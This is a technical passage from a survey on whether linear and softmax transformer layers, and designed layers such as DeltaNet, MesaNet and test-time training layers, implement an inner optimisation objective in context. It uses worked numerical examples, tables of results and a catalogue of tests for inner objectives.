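The inputs are independent random vectors and y_i = W*x_i, where W* is a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. The first layer still binds every neighbouring pair. This produces the n correct pairs (x_i, y_i) and also n − 1 false pairs (y_i, x_{i+1}), in which the "answer" is a fresh random vector. The inner loss becomes

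Σ ½‖y_i − Φx_i‖² + Σ ½‖x_{i+1} − Φy_i‖².

The second sum contains no information about W*, but it affects where the minimum lies. In a long prompt, the best Φ for the false pairs alone is zero, because y_i does not help to predict x_{i+1}. The inputs and the answers have the same covariance, so the two sums have equal weight and the whole loss is smallest at Φ = ½W*, which makes predictions half the right size even with a perfect optimiser.

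False pairs do more damage when there are few examples, because their randomness has not yet averaged out. For example, in one dimension with the rule y = x, the prompt could be 1, 1, −2, −2, −1. The least-squares Φ is the sum of the products of inputs and targets divided by the sum of the squared inputs.

| Query | Correct pairs | False pairs | Φ | Prediction | Squared error ÷ error of answering zero |
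|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −2 | (1, 1) | (1, −2) | −0.5 | 1 | 2.25 |
| −1 | (1, 1), (−2, −2) | (1, −2), (−2, −1) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

The first layer binds the query to the answer before it, so the query is the second half of a false pair. With only the correct pairs, Φ would be 1 from the second query onwards.

The transformer's average error also rises briefly before it falls. Researchers had already seen this early rise in large language models but did not understand it well, and von Oswald and colleagues propose the false pairs as one cause. As a control, they ran ordinary least squares on the same mixture of correct and false pairs. Its error curve was similar, with the same early rise, which suggests that the pairs cause the rise rather than the way the model fits them.

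They then reduced the fault without retraining the model by inserting a separator token between examples (x_1, y_1, separator, x_2, y_2, ...) and tuning only that token's values to lower the regression error. With the separator between each answer and the next input, performance improved considerably. Tuning a second token at the start of the prompt further improved the first few predictions. The separator has to do more than keep the examples apart. In the idealised least-squares model, a separator of zeros would stop the random vectors x_{i+1} from serving as false answers, but the new pairs (y_i, 0) would still pull Φ towards ½W*.

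With doubled inputs, more gradient steps of a suitable size on R would have reached the right answer. Here the inner loss has the right form, a sum of squared errors, but half of its training set is wrong, so optimising it better leads to ½W*. Binding every neighbouring pair was correct in the training sequences, so testing on such sequences would not have exposed the problem.

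## What several layers optimise

A single layer starts from w = 0, where the curvature of its objective has no effect on the gradient. A second layer starts from a nonzero w, so its output depends on the curvature. Adding layers therefore rules out some objectives that fit one layer equally well, although causal masking and varying noise create new difficulties.

### A second gradient step

Lemma 1 of Ahn, Cheng and colleagues covers a stack of L linear attention layers whose weights all have the sparse form of the one-layer solution, with a matrix A_ℓ in the upper block of W^KQ. Up to sign, the stack's prediction is w_L·x_q, where w_0 = 0 and

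w_{ℓ+1} = w_ℓ − A_ℓ(Sw_ℓ − b).

The L layers perform L steps of preconditioned gradient descent on a single loss, R. Each layer leaves the inputs unchanged and replaces the context answers with the remaining errors. The next layer computes the same products of inputs but multiplies them by these errors, which gives the gradient of R at the new w.

Take two one-dimensional layers, each with a step size of ½. On the running prompt, S = 2.5 and b = 5, so the first layer gives w = 2.5. Suppose that the objective is ½Hw² − 5w, with an unknown curvature H. The second step then gives

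w = 2.5 − ½(2.5H − 5) = 5 − 1.25H.

The two-layer stack returns 1.875. Steps on the squared error (H = 2.5) also end at 1.875, but repeated steps on Q (H = 2) stay at 2.5, which is already the minimum of Q, so they no longer match the stack's output.

A second prompt confirms that the curvature comes from the prompt. The pairs (0.5, 2) and (1.5, 6) also have b = 5, but S = 1.25 and w* = 4. One layer returns 2.5 for both prompts, whereas two layers return 1.875 and 3.44, closer to the right answers of 2 and 4. In general the two-layer model is

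w = (A_0 + A_1 − A_1SA_0)b,

and the last term contains the prompt's covariance.

This argument assumes that both layers optimise the same objective. The exact-minimum reading can still treat the whole stack as minimising ½(2.67)w² − 5w, whose minimum is also at w = 1.875, but it fails on some other prompts. With two step sizes of ½, the stack returns (1 − S/4)b, and the multiplier is negative when S is greater than 4. For example, the pairs (1, 1) and (3, 3) give S = 5, b = 5 and w = −1.25, which can't minimise any penalty minus b·w. Gradient descent on R describes this prompt too, with steps so large that they diverge.

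### Global minima and critical points

Lemma 1 describes what a stack with these weights computes, but not whether training produces those weights. Ahn and colleagues' theorems about training become weaker as the network gets deeper. A global minimum has the lowest possible training loss, while a critical point is any point where the gradient of that loss is zero, including saddle points.

| Network | Weights allowed | Data | Result |
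|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | Any | Inputs with covariance Λ, standard normal w* | A global minimum takes one preconditioned step |
| Two layers | Sparse form, symmetric A_0 and A_1 | Λ = I, standard normal w* | A global minimum within this form has diagonal A_0 and A_1 |
| L layers | Sparse form | Inputs with covariance Λ, w* with covariance Λ⁻¹ | The gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero among weights with A_ℓ = a_ℓΛ⁻¹ |
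| L layers | Sparse form plus a free input block in W^PV | As above | The same, with input blocks that are multiples of the identity |

The last two results don't show that training reaches these points, or that the loss there is low. Ahn and colleagues also prove that the training loss can have several critical points. But when they trained three layers of the sparse form from random starting weights, the loss fell almost to zero and all three matrices converged to multiples of Λ⁻¹. The inputs were five-dimensional, with variances from 0.0625 to 1.

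A looped network, which applies one layer repeatedly, has fewer weights and permits a stronger result. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Gatmiry and colleagues that the trained loop takes exactly L steps of gradient descent, with a shared preconditioner that approaches Λ⁻¹ as prompts get longer. However, *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) notes that this proof guarantees no lower error than a single ordinary step. It proves a better bound, which shows that looping helps from the second pass onwards and that a number of loops proportional to log d is enough to make the loss very small.

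On the one-dimensional task with two exact examples per prompt, one layer has a training loss of 0.25. A second step lowers it to 0.198 at best if both passes share a step size (0.38), and to 0.167 if two separate layers use step sizes of 0.79 and 0.21, in either order. On the running prompt, the separate layers return w = 2.92, which is further from 2 than the single layer's 2.5, because training lowers the average error without necessarily lowering the error on every prompt.

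### GD++, which also transforms the inputs

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues trained a looped two-layer network and a network of five separate layers. Both generally outperformed the same number of plain gradient steps. A variant that they called GD++ described them better. In GD++, each layer takes a gradient step and also replaces every input x, including the query, with

x − γSx.

This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, which makes the variances more equal. For example, let S = diag(1, 0.1) and w* = (1, 1). A first step of size 1 gives w = (1, 0.1). A second plain step of the same size gives only (1, 0.19), and a step size above 2 would be unstable in the first direction. With γ = ½, GD++ multiplies the two input coordinates by 0.5 and 0.95, so their variances become 0.25 and 0.09. The second layer can then safely use a step size of 4, which gives (1, 0.42).

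The loss can stay the same even though the inputs change. If earlier layers have multiplied the inputs by a matrix T, a step of size η on the transformed inputs changes w by −ηT²∇R(w), where R is the squared error on the original inputs. GD++ is therefore gradient descent on R with a preconditioner, T², computed from the prompt. In the example, the second layer's preconditioner is diag(1, 3.61).

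A forum post, *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, accepts the one-layer result but objects to extending it to deeper networks. It points out that the deeper networks' predictions did not respond to changes in the input the way plain gradient descent's do. The two matched only after the experimenters switched to GD++, which gave them free variables to adjust until the results fitted. The post also asks why one-layer networks don't learn GD++ if it works better.

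Ahn and colleagues answer the last question in a footnote. The training loss doesn't depend on how the final layer transforms its inputs, because no later layer uses the transformed inputs. The same is true of the only layer in a one-layer network, since it is also the final layer.

Free variables are hardly a serious concern for the looped network, where GD++ adds only γ. They matter more for the five-layer network, where the fit used ten extra parameters. Agreement in that network was also weaker when the experimenters interpolated between the weights or tested inputs outside the training distribution.

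Later work derived the same form from the training loss, in the final theorem in the table, instead of fitting it to predictions. When Ahn and colleagues trained three layers with free input blocks, those blocks approached multiples of the identity. The preconditioners also grew from layer to layer, which makes sense because later layers receive inputs with more equal variances.

In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained linear transformers to fill in a missing block of a matrix, a task that includes regression as a special case. They cut each layer from eight attention heads to one with little effect on the error. The remaining weight products were almost diagonal, with three distinct numbers per layer. The update rule they extracted reproduced the activations after every layer (mean squared difference below 0.0006),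 which is a stricter test than matching the final predictions.

Lutz and colleagues recognise their rule as GD++ but argue against describing it as gradient descent, because training never gives the network a parameter w, only data with a gap to fill. They find that the rule more closely resembles Newton–Schulz iteration, a method for inverting matrices, because repeated transformations make the inputs vary equally in every direction. The formula with T² shows that this resemblance is compatible with gradient descent on R. The two descriptions give the same numbers at every layer but differ in whether they treat the changing inputs or the implied w as the main calculation.

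### How causal masking biases a stack

In the stacks above, every context token could use every other. Under the causal masking of language models, a token cannot use later ones. After the first masked layer, the error stored at an early token therefore comes from a model based on fewer examples than the error at a later token. The second layer then adds up errors from different models, and the sum is generally not the gradient of R at the query's current w.

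More layers don't remove the bias. Let the inputs be (1, 0) and (1, 1) and let w* = (1, 1), so that the answers are 1 and 2. With many small steps, the error at each token goes to zero:

1. The first token's model uses only the first example and ends at (1, 0).
2. The second token's model can differ from this only by a multiple of the second input. It fits the second answer at (1.5, 0.5).
3. The query uses the same two examples, so its model also ends at (1.5, 0.5).

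For the query (1, 0), the masked stack predicts 1.5, but the right answer is 1. Unmasked gradient descent would reach the weights (1, 1). The masked stack passes through the examples once, fitting each in turn, which is the online gradient descent that Ding and colleagues described.

Much of the theory avoids this problem by assumption. In Bordelon and colleagues' deep model, the mask only stops query tokens from updating the rest of the network. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) proves that K layers approximate K gradient steps, but assumes that a long-context approximation holds equally well at every position, so early tokens have the same model as late ones.

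### Proposition 2 and the query's inverse covariance

Proposition 2 of von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues gives a construction that minimises the squared error plus a ridge penalty and works under causal masking. Each token keeps an unchanged copy of the previous item, and the layers work on a separate copy of the current item. In regression terms, the layers turn the query x_q step by step into approximately (S + kI)⁻¹x_q, where k is the strength of the penalty. A final layer takes one gradient step from zero using the transformed query. With enough layers, this gives the ridge prediction. The bias disappears because the transformed copies at earlier tokens never enter the sums.

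Without a penalty, each layer can replace its current copy q with

q + α(x_q − Sq).

On the running prompt, with the query 3 and α = 0.2, the copy goes from 3 to 2.1, 1.65 and 1.43, approaching 3/2.5 = 1.2. The final layer multiplies the copy by b = 5, so predictions from these successive copies would be 15, 10.5, 8.25 and 7.1, approaching the correct answer of 6. The full construction can also add a momentum term, which uses the difference between the last two copies to speed up convergence.

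If q started at zero instead, the predictions would be 3, 4.5 and 5.25, the same as those of gradient descent on w with a step size of 0.2. Improving w and transforming the query can therefore give the same output for every prompt and differ only in their intermediate activations. Gradient descent improves the prediction at every layer, while in Proposition 2 no prediction appears until the last layer.

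### What the trained networks contain

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained a six-layer linear attention network to predict the next item of sequences from random linear systems. The weight matrices consisted largely of blocks that looked like multiples of the identity. They replaced each block with its average value times the identity, which left 16 parameters per attention head instead of 3,200. The compressed network had almost the same test loss as the original, and so did a network with weights halfway between the two. The trained network's calculation is therefore much simpler than its number of weights suggests. But the compressed formula is still convoluted, and they couldn't match it exactly to Proposition 2.

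Linear probes are simple linear models trained to recover a chosen quantity from a layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that later layers use it. One set of probes was trained to recover the next item of the sequence, and another to recover the current item multiplied by the inverse covariance. Both became more accurate with depth and with longer contexts. This suggests a hybrid method that improves its prediction from layer to layer, as in gradient descent, while also building up the preconditioned input of Proposition 2. Probes of a standard seven-layer softmax transformer gave similar results.

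Good final predictions don't guarantee the improvement from layer to layer. In the one-dimensional example with step sizes of 0.79 and 0.21, both orders give the same output on every prompt. On the running prompt, though, R falls from 5 to 4.72 and then 1.05 if the larger step comes first, and to 1.11 and then 1.05 if the smaller one does. Training on the final prediction alone gives no reason to prefer one order, so the probes provide evidence that is missing from the loss curves.

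The study also partly answers the complaint about free parameters. Networks with k attention layers had almost the same error curves as k steps of Proposition 2, both for the six-layer linear network and for softmax transformers with three and seven layers. The experimenters tuned the settings of Proposition 2 for the lowest prediction error, so the agreement can't be explained by adjusting parameters to imitate the networks. However, different algorithms can still have the same error curve.

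### Newton's method

A competing account comes from softmax transformers. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, compared the layers of a GPT-2-style network with gradient descent and with iterative Newton's method. The latter repeatedly improves an estimate M of the inverse of S by replacing it with

2M − MSM,

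and uses w = Mb. On the running prompt, starting from M = 0.2, the estimates are 0.2, 0.3, 0.375 and 0.398, approaching 0.4. The remaining error, as a share of w*, goes from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 only halves the error each time, so it needs eight steps to reach 1/256.

The advantage is larger when S has very unequal eigenvalues. The number of gradient steps grows in proportion to the condition number κ (the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest), while the number of Newton iterations grows only with the logarithm of κ. The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) reports the same dependence on κ for a looped linear network built to run gradient descent.

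Fu and colleagues trained a new output layer on the activations at each depth, then compared its predictions and the w they implied with those of each algorithm. Each middle layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. Gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to make the same progress, and some single layers matched hundreds of gradient descent steps. Unequal variances hardly slowed the transformer, which again fits Newton's method better. Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates Newton's method.

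Their evidence is strong against plain gradient descent as the optimiser, but not against R as the objective. In the example, the Newton estimates are exactly those reached after one, two, four and eight gradient steps on R. GD++ also makes the two accounts more alike, since Lutz and colleagues prove that the number of layers their version of GD++ needs grows only with log κ.

### Prompts with different noise levels

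When the noise level varies between prompts, no objective with a fixed ridge penalty is right for all of them, because the best penalty grows with the noise. On the running prompt, the ideal w falls from 1.67 to 1.11 when the noise variance rises from 1 to 4.

Vladymyrov, von Oswald and colleagues prove in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* that every layer of a linear transformer has an implied regression model with its own w. When they trained such networks on prompts with different noise levels, the networks learned an algorithm that combined momentum with a rescaling that depended on the noise.

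A second layer can do such a rescaling because the query's answer slot already contains a prediction instead of a zero. If the key-query product also compares answer slots, the layer can multiply the prediction by the average squared error on the context and by a constant, then add the result to the prediction. If the constant is negative, large errors shrink the prediction, much as a stronger ridge penalty would.

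The average squared error depends on the answers, so w is no longer a linear function of b. The earlier tests for an objective assumed that the penalty depended only on the inputs. If the penalty can also depend on the answers, the squared distance from the network's own output is again a valid objective, but a degenerate one that fits any network. It is still reasonable to describe the network as approximating ridge regression with an estimated noise level, but that objective has to be chosen partly because it makes sense of the task.

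### Whether one objective still fits

For an unmasked linear stack trained on exact regression, R describes every layer, with a different preconditioner for each. R also explains why depth helps when the covariance varies between prompts. In the earlier example with long prompts and exponentially distributed variances, the best single layer had 1/3 of the error of always answering zero. Two layers of plain gradient steps can lower this fraction to 1/6, and six can lower it to 1/28.

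The same description predicts that an additional layer can make the prediction worse. Suppose a looped layer learns a step size of 1 from long prompts whose inputs have variance 1, and then receives inputs twice as large. Its first pass gives 4w*, an error three times the size of w*, and its second gives −8w*, an error nine times the size of w*. The inner objective is still lowest at w*, but the step size suits only the training inputs.

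Several layers can also distinguish the logistic loss from the squared error, which one step on labels of +1 or −1 could not do. Take the inputs 1 and 2, both with label +1, and a first step to w = 0.6. A second squared-error step stays there, because 0.6 is the least-squares solution, while a second logistic step moves to 0.93. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) trained looped transformers on classification with 5, 10 and 20 layers. Deeper networks estimated w* more accurately, and the trained weights of the 20-layer network had the structure needed for repeated normalised gradient steps. These steps use the gradient's direction but not its length.

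Repeated layers do not by themselves show that a network has an objective, however. *Looped Transformers* also describes constructions that combine a list of elements from a finite group or follow a chain of references through a sequence. Like the regression networks, these repeat one layer, but their calculations have no obvious loss to descend.

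## Layers with an inner objective built in

The designers of some newer layers choose the inner objective themselves. They specify a loss and an optimiser, and the layer runs that optimiser on every sequence it processes. This makes claims about the inner objective easier to check than in the networks described so far, where researchers had to infer it from trained weights, because an experimenter can change the loss or the number or direction of the optimiser's steps and see how the predictions change.

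The layer fits a temporary matrix Φ to map each key k to its value v, then applies Φ to a query q. The designers fix only the form of the inner loss. The keys, values and queries are learned projections of the tokens, so training still determines the regression's inputs and targets. A low inner loss doesn't guarantee a useful layer. If training made every value zero, Φ = 0 would fit perfectly and the layer would contribute nothing.

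### Three losses for one memory

In *MesaNet*, von Oswald and colleagues describe three layers by the loss that each one lowers. Here β is a step size:

| Layer | Inner loss | New Φ after reading (k, v) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | −v·Φk on the newest pair | Φ + βvkᵀ |
| DeltaNet | ½‖v − Φk‖² on the newest pair | Φ + β(v − Φk)kᵀ |
| Mesa-layer | Sum of ½‖v_i − Φk_i‖² over all pairs so far, plus a ridge penalty | The exact minimum |

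The layers behave differently when the same key appears with two values. Suppose the key 1 comes first with the value 2 and then with the value 5, and β = 1. Linear attention adds the values, so Φ goes from 2 to 7. DeltaNet subtracts its current prediction before writing, so Φ goes from 2 to 5. The mesa-layer fits both pairs at once and, with a negligible penalty, ends at the average value, 3.5. The best answer is 5 if the second value replaces the first, and 3.5 if both are noisy measurements of one quantity. Many of these layers also have a forget gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from each token and uses to scale down everything earlier. With a gate of 0.5, the mesa-layer would end at 4.

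*Memory by Design* (Dowling, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) derives such updates from explicit assumptions about the data. It treats the memory as an unknown quantity and estimates it with a Bayesian filter. If each value is a noisy reading of the memory at its key, the exact filter tracks both an estimate and its uncertainty. Resetting that uncertainty to be equal in all directions at every step gives DeltaNet. Linear attention is the exact filter for a different model, in which each value is evidence about a separate quantity that the layer adds to the memory. So even a designed update can have more than one derivation. DeltaNet's update is both a gradient step on one pair's squared error and an approximate Bayesian estimate from all the pairs.

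*Preconditioned DeltaNet* (Tumma, Loo and Rus, 2026) proves that linear attention and DeltaNet both give the exact ridge solution, as the mesa-layer does, when their preconditioner is the inverse of the summed kkᵀ plus the penalty. For example, with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a penalty of 0.25w² on the summed loss, the mesa-layer's weight goes from 0 to 1.33 and then to 1.82. DeltaNet follows the same path with step sizes of 0.67 and then 0.18, but a constant step size of 0.1 takes it only to 0.92.

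### How MesaNet finds the minimum

The mesa-layer keeps two running sums, G for the products vkᵀ and H for the products kkᵀ. Its output is

G(H + P)⁻¹q,

where the diagonal matrix P sets the penalty. In the example G = 10, H = 5 and P = 0.5, so the query 3 gives 5.45. The penalty keeps this a little below the right answer, 6.

The first version of the layer, by von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, updated the inverse one token at a time, so it could not use parallel hardware well. At 400 million parameters it already trained about ten times slower, and it could not learn with forget gates. Its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better) was about 23% worse.

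MesaNet solves (H + P)q* = q for a transformed query q* without computing the inverse, then applies ordinary linear attention to q*. This is the strategy of Proposition 2 in the previous section. It uses the conjugate gradient method as its solver. Most of the computation in each solver step has the same form as linear attention, so existing parallel code can run it. With no solver steps, q* equals q and the layer is gated linear attention. The main models used 30 steps.

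To test the layer in language modelling, von Oswald and colleagues trained billion-parameter models on 50 billion tokens. They changed only the layer that combines information across tokens and tuned the learning rate for each model.

| Model | Average perplexity | Recall from the prompt (%) | Unscrambling words from 100 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 14.05 | 40.5 | 7.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 13.87 | 39.5 | 8.9 |
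| MesaNet | 13.79 | 41.8 | 10.1 |
| Softmax transformer | Similar to MesaNet | 52.3 | 7.0 |

Gated DeltaNet is the fairest comparison for MesaNet because both have forget gates. MesaNet beats it by under 1% in perplexity and by somewhat more in recall. The transformer recalls far more than either because it keeps every token, while the other models compress the sequence into a fixed-size memory.

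Running fewer solver steps at test time makes the inner solution less accurate, and this made a trained MesaNet's predictions worse, mainly late in the sequence, where the equations are harder to solve. A rule that stopped the solver once its error was small enough matched the full model with about nine steps on average.

Other work also improved on DeltaNet by optimising the squared error better. Tumma and colleagues consider MesaNet's solver prone to numerical instability in training, although its designers present it as stable. Tumma and colleagues use a preconditioner that needs less compute and keeps only the diagonal of H, and they report consistent gains at 340 million and one billion parameters. *OSDN* (2026) learns a preconditioner as it processes the input, which raised DeltaNet's recall score from 0.150 to 0.198.

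### Test-time training with the gradient reversed

Test-time training replaces the matrix Φ with a small neural network f. As the layer processes its input, it takes gradient steps on the weights of f so that f(k) fits v, and then outputs f(q). Liu and colleagues argue that trained models don't match designers' usual description of this as storage and retrieval, in which the inner steps store the pairs and the query looks one up.

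The experiments used two systems. LaCT, which updates its inner network once per large chunk of tokens, was tested on language modelling and on generating new views of a scene. ViTTT was tested on image classification. One experiment reversed the sign of the inner gradient, so that each step raised the inner loss, and trained the models from scratch that way. Another fed the keys to the inner network f in place of the queries.

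| | Language, perplexity | New views, image quality (dB) | Image classification, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

None of the changes did much harm, and some scores improved slightly. When Liu and colleagues gave trained LaCT models extra inner steps at test time, the inner loss fell but performance got worse on both tasks. They also plotted the keys and queries of a view-generating model and found them in clearly different regions, so f receives queries unlike the keys it has just fitted.

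### The rewriting as linear attention

Their explanation is a theorem. Suppose that the last operation in f multiplies some hidden features φ(x) by a matrix W, with no bias, so that f(x) = Wφ(x), and that the layer takes one gradient step per input. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to W is the slope of the loss at the output, ∂L/∂f, times φ(k)ᵀ. After a step of size η, the output for a query is therefore

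(W + gφ(k)ᵀ)φ(q), with g = −η ∂L/∂f.

This is linear attention with φ(k) as the key, g as the value and φ(q) as the query, plus a starting matrix W. If the step also changes the hidden layers, φ(q) uses their new weights and φ(k) uses their old ones. Each additional token adds another such term, and momentum only changes how much each term counts. ViTTT's inner network has a slightly different form, which Liu and colleagues handle in separate derivations.

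Both systems use the loss −v·f(k), for which g = ηv. Gradient ascent changes g to −ηv, but the layer computes the original function again if training also flips the sign of the learned projection that produces v. Keys can replace queries because the update changes φ, so the same token still has different features before and after it. Extra steps change the attention operation from the one the rest of the network was trained with.

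A layer rewritten as linear attention can still have an inner objective, because linear attention is itself a gradient step on −v·Φk. The two descriptions are equally exact. The theorem also applies to the squared error, where g = η(v − f(k)) contains the current prediction f(k), so DeltaNet satisfies the theorem and still corrects its errors.

To measure how much the inner machinery contributes, Liu and colleagues removed it in six stages, ending with plain linear attention:

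| | Language, perplexity | New views (dB) | Image accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Updating only the last layer of f | 15.93 | 25.97 | 79.63% |
| Plain linear attention | 16.80 | 25.73 | 79.54% |

The original model beats plain linear attention by 0.37 in perplexity and 0.21 dB, and loses to it slightly on images. (The paper also gives larger gaps of 0.87 and 0.24 dB, which take the best simplified model as the standard.)

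Most of the increase in perplexity came at the final stage, when removing gradient orthogonalisation raised it from 15.97 to 16.80. This operation equalises each update across directions, as the Muon optimiser does, and it doesn't fit the rewriting exactly. In one dimension it keeps only the sign of a number, so two tokens that each contribute +1 produce a combined update of 1, not 2, and their contributions no longer add up. The theorem therefore does not cover the component that helped most in language modelling.

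### Why ascent can do as well as descent

The ascent models were trained from scratch, so all their other weights could adapt. A model trained with ascent may have learned to flip the sign of its values and perform descent on those, which is the same sign ambiguity found in a single layer. The experiment shows that the designer's choice of sign is arbitrary for this loss, but not that the inner steps store nothing.

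Hu (2026), in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, replies to Liu and colleagues and proves a version of this symmetry. With a dot-product loss and a linear last layer without bias, reversing the gradient changes no output if the starting weights of that layer and the projection after it also change sign. Training need not find this mirrored solution, but because it exists, equal performance is compatible with either account of the inner loop. Hu also inspected ViTTT's code and found that its ascent option reverses the updates in one branch but not in the convolution branch, so the image result comes from a model that performed ascent only in part.

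The squared error has no such symmetry, since reversing the sign of the values doesn't correct the term that contains the prediction. Suppose a one-dimensional DeltaNet reads the pair (1, 2) twenty times with a step size of 0.1. Descent brings its weight to 1.76, close to the target of 2. Ascent with reversed values takes the same first step, but its weight reaches 11.5 and grows faster with each step. Linear attention reaches 4. When Hu trained small classifiers with a squared-error inner loss from scratch, descent reached 79.5% accuracy and ascent 70.4%, averaged over three runs. With eight classes, guessing would give 12.5%, so the other weights compensated for much of the damage.

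Changing a model after training is a different experiment. Hu did this with TTT-Linear, a language model whose inner loss is a squared error on a normalised prediction, and measured its perplexity on about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*:

| Change to the trained 760-million-parameter model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 12.77 |
| Remove the prediction from the inner gradient | 13.15 |
| Stop the inner updates | 54.18 |
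| Reverse the inner updates | 2,596 |

A larger model showed the same pattern. Both models depend heavily on the inner updates and their direction, so despite the symmetry, the sign still matters once training has settled on one. They depend much less on comparing each new value with the memory's current prediction, which distinguishes error correction from simply adding new pairs. On this text, that part of the gradient improved perplexity by only about 3%. These results fit linear attention better than a regression solver. However, the rest of the gradient still depends on the prediction through the normalisation, and a novel that may have been in the training data is a weak test of whether a memory can replace old facts.

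*ChangeT³* (2026) explicitly separates the two kinds of experiment for a network that detects changes between satellite images. Training the network without inner updates lowered its F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, from 80.6 to 78.6. The other weights could replace most, but not all, of what the inner updates did.

### Extra steps and the choice of loss

Two explanations for why extra steps lower the inner loss but harm performance are consistent with the storage account. The first, which Liu and colleagues point out, is the mismatch with training. The second is that the inner loss can keep falling while the squared error grows. On the running prompt, the average of −v·Φk is −5w, which has no minimum. Steps of size 0.5 take w to 2.5, 5 and 7.5, and the inner loss falls from −12.5 to −25 and −37.5, while the squared error on the same pairs rises from 0.3 to 11.3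 and 37.8. LaCT limits this growth by normalising its weights, but its loss still measures how far the output points along v, not how close it is to v, so a lower loss need not mean a better memory.

MesaNet's inner loss has a minimum, and its solver stops there. A more exact inner solution gave better predictions, whereas the extra-steps experiment suggested the opposite. Part of the MesaNet evidence has the same weakness as that experiment, because a model trained with 30 solver steps was also run under unfamiliar conditions when it was given fewer. The comparison with Gated DeltaNet avoids this problem because each model was trained with its own inner optimiser, but MesaNet's advantage was small. The optimiser alone can't be credited for that advantage, because MesaNet fits all the pairs so far, while Gated DeltaNet takes its step on only the newest one.

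The difference in loss may reconcile the two sets of results. With a dot-product loss, a retrained network can adapt to the direction of the steps, and there is no natural point at which to stop taking them. With a squared error, the direction matters, and solving the problem more accurately helps a little. Liu and colleagues tested only systems with a dot-product loss. *Vision-TTT* (2026) notes that one of these, ViTTT, reduces to a form of gated linear attention because it takes a single step on the whole input at once. Liu and colleagues expect their theorems to extend to Titans and Atlas, which also use key-value losses, but have not run those experiments. They also do not cover methods that train the inner loop on the network's final loss.

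Later work on LaCT supports part of their case. In *DeltaTTT*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) trained language models with half a billion parameters and compared two ways of computing the inner gradients. The usual method computes them at the inner network's current weights, so each update can depend on what the memory already contains. The alternative always computes them at the starting weights, so earlier updates don't affect them. The alternative was better at finding a single fact hidden in a long text, with 37.9% accuracy against 28.3%.

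Li and colleagues blame the difficulty of the optimisation rather than the idea of a memory. They fitted a linear map and a two-layer network to the same fixed keys and values. After one pass over the data, the linear map could have the lower error, and the larger network's advantage appeared only with more passes. Their design gives each of two inner layers a separate squared error and a DeltaNet update, and it found the hidden fact 50.5% of the time. The squared error can't explain all of the gain over plain DeltaNet, which found the fact 25.0% of the time in the same surrounding network, but 40.5% once its memory began from a learned starting point.

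*Modular TTT* (2026) also finds that deeper inner networks bring no improvement, and explains that training has to find both a good inner model and a way of factorising it that suits the next step. For example, suppose the inner model is w = w_1w_2. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give w = 1, so they make identical predictions, but a small gradient step on w_1 and w_2 moves w about 50 times as far in the second case because the change is proportional to w_1² + w_2².

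More inner optimisation does help in some systems. *GradMem* (2026) takes gradient steps on a few memory vectors at the model's input, so that the whole model can reconstruct the context from them. With one step, it was about as accurate as TTT-Linear on a key-value retrieval task. With more steps, it was the most accurate method overall, even though its memory held 1,024 numbers, compared with about 49,000 for LaCT.

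## Tests for an inner objective

A claim about an inner objective usually comes with a claim about an optimiser, for example that a layer takes one gradient step on the squared error R. Researchers have tested such claims in eight main ways. Each test can rule out some rival explanations, but none can distinguish between two objectives that lead to the same calculation on every prompt.

| Test | What it measures | What it can exclude | What it leaves standing |
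|---|---|---|---|
| Equal loss | Average error over many prompts | Methods that are more or less accurate | Methods with equal average error but different answers |
| Equal predictions | Answers to individual prompts | Methods that answer the tested prompts differently | Other ways of computing the same answers |
| Cosine similarity of sensitivities | The direction of w | Models that weigh the inputs in different proportions | Any positive rescaling of w |
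| Averaging trained and constructed weights | The loss halfway between two solutions | Unrelated weights that happen to have equal loss | Other objectives that fit the same weights |
| Linear probes | Information in the activations | Methods that should leave different information there | Information that later layers ignore |
| Replacing layers with a known calculation | Whether the calculation can do a layer's job | Mechanisms that the replacement can't imitate | Mechanisms that it can imitate |
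| Changing the input distribution | Answers to unfamiliar prompts | Methods that agree only on familiar prompts | Methods that agree on every prompt |
| Intervening on the inner update | How predictions depend on the update | Updates that have no effect or a different effect | Objectives with the same gradient |

### Loss, predictions and sensitivities

Equal loss is the weakest evidence about the inner objective, because layers with the same loss can make different predictions. In the one-dimensional example with training loss ¼ + (a − ½)², layers with a = 0.4 and a = 0.6 have the same loss. Given the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3, the first layer predicts 6 and the second predicts 9.

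Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues therefore also compared the trained layer with a gradient step on individual prompts. They measured the difference between the two predictions and the difference between their sensitivities, meaning how fast each prediction changes as the query changes. A linear layer predicts w·x_q, so its sensitivity is w, and the inner model can be recovered without looking at the trained layer's weights. After training, the cosine similarity of the sensitivities (the cosine of the angle between them) was almost 1, and the distances between the predictions and between the sensitivities were very small.

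The distance matters because cosine similarity ignores length and can hide large errors. In the example with variances 1 and 0.1, the layer returns about (0.83, 0.45) when w* = (1, 1). The second weight is less than half its true value, yet the cosine similarity with w* is 0.96. In one dimension, cosine similarity can only be 1 or −1.

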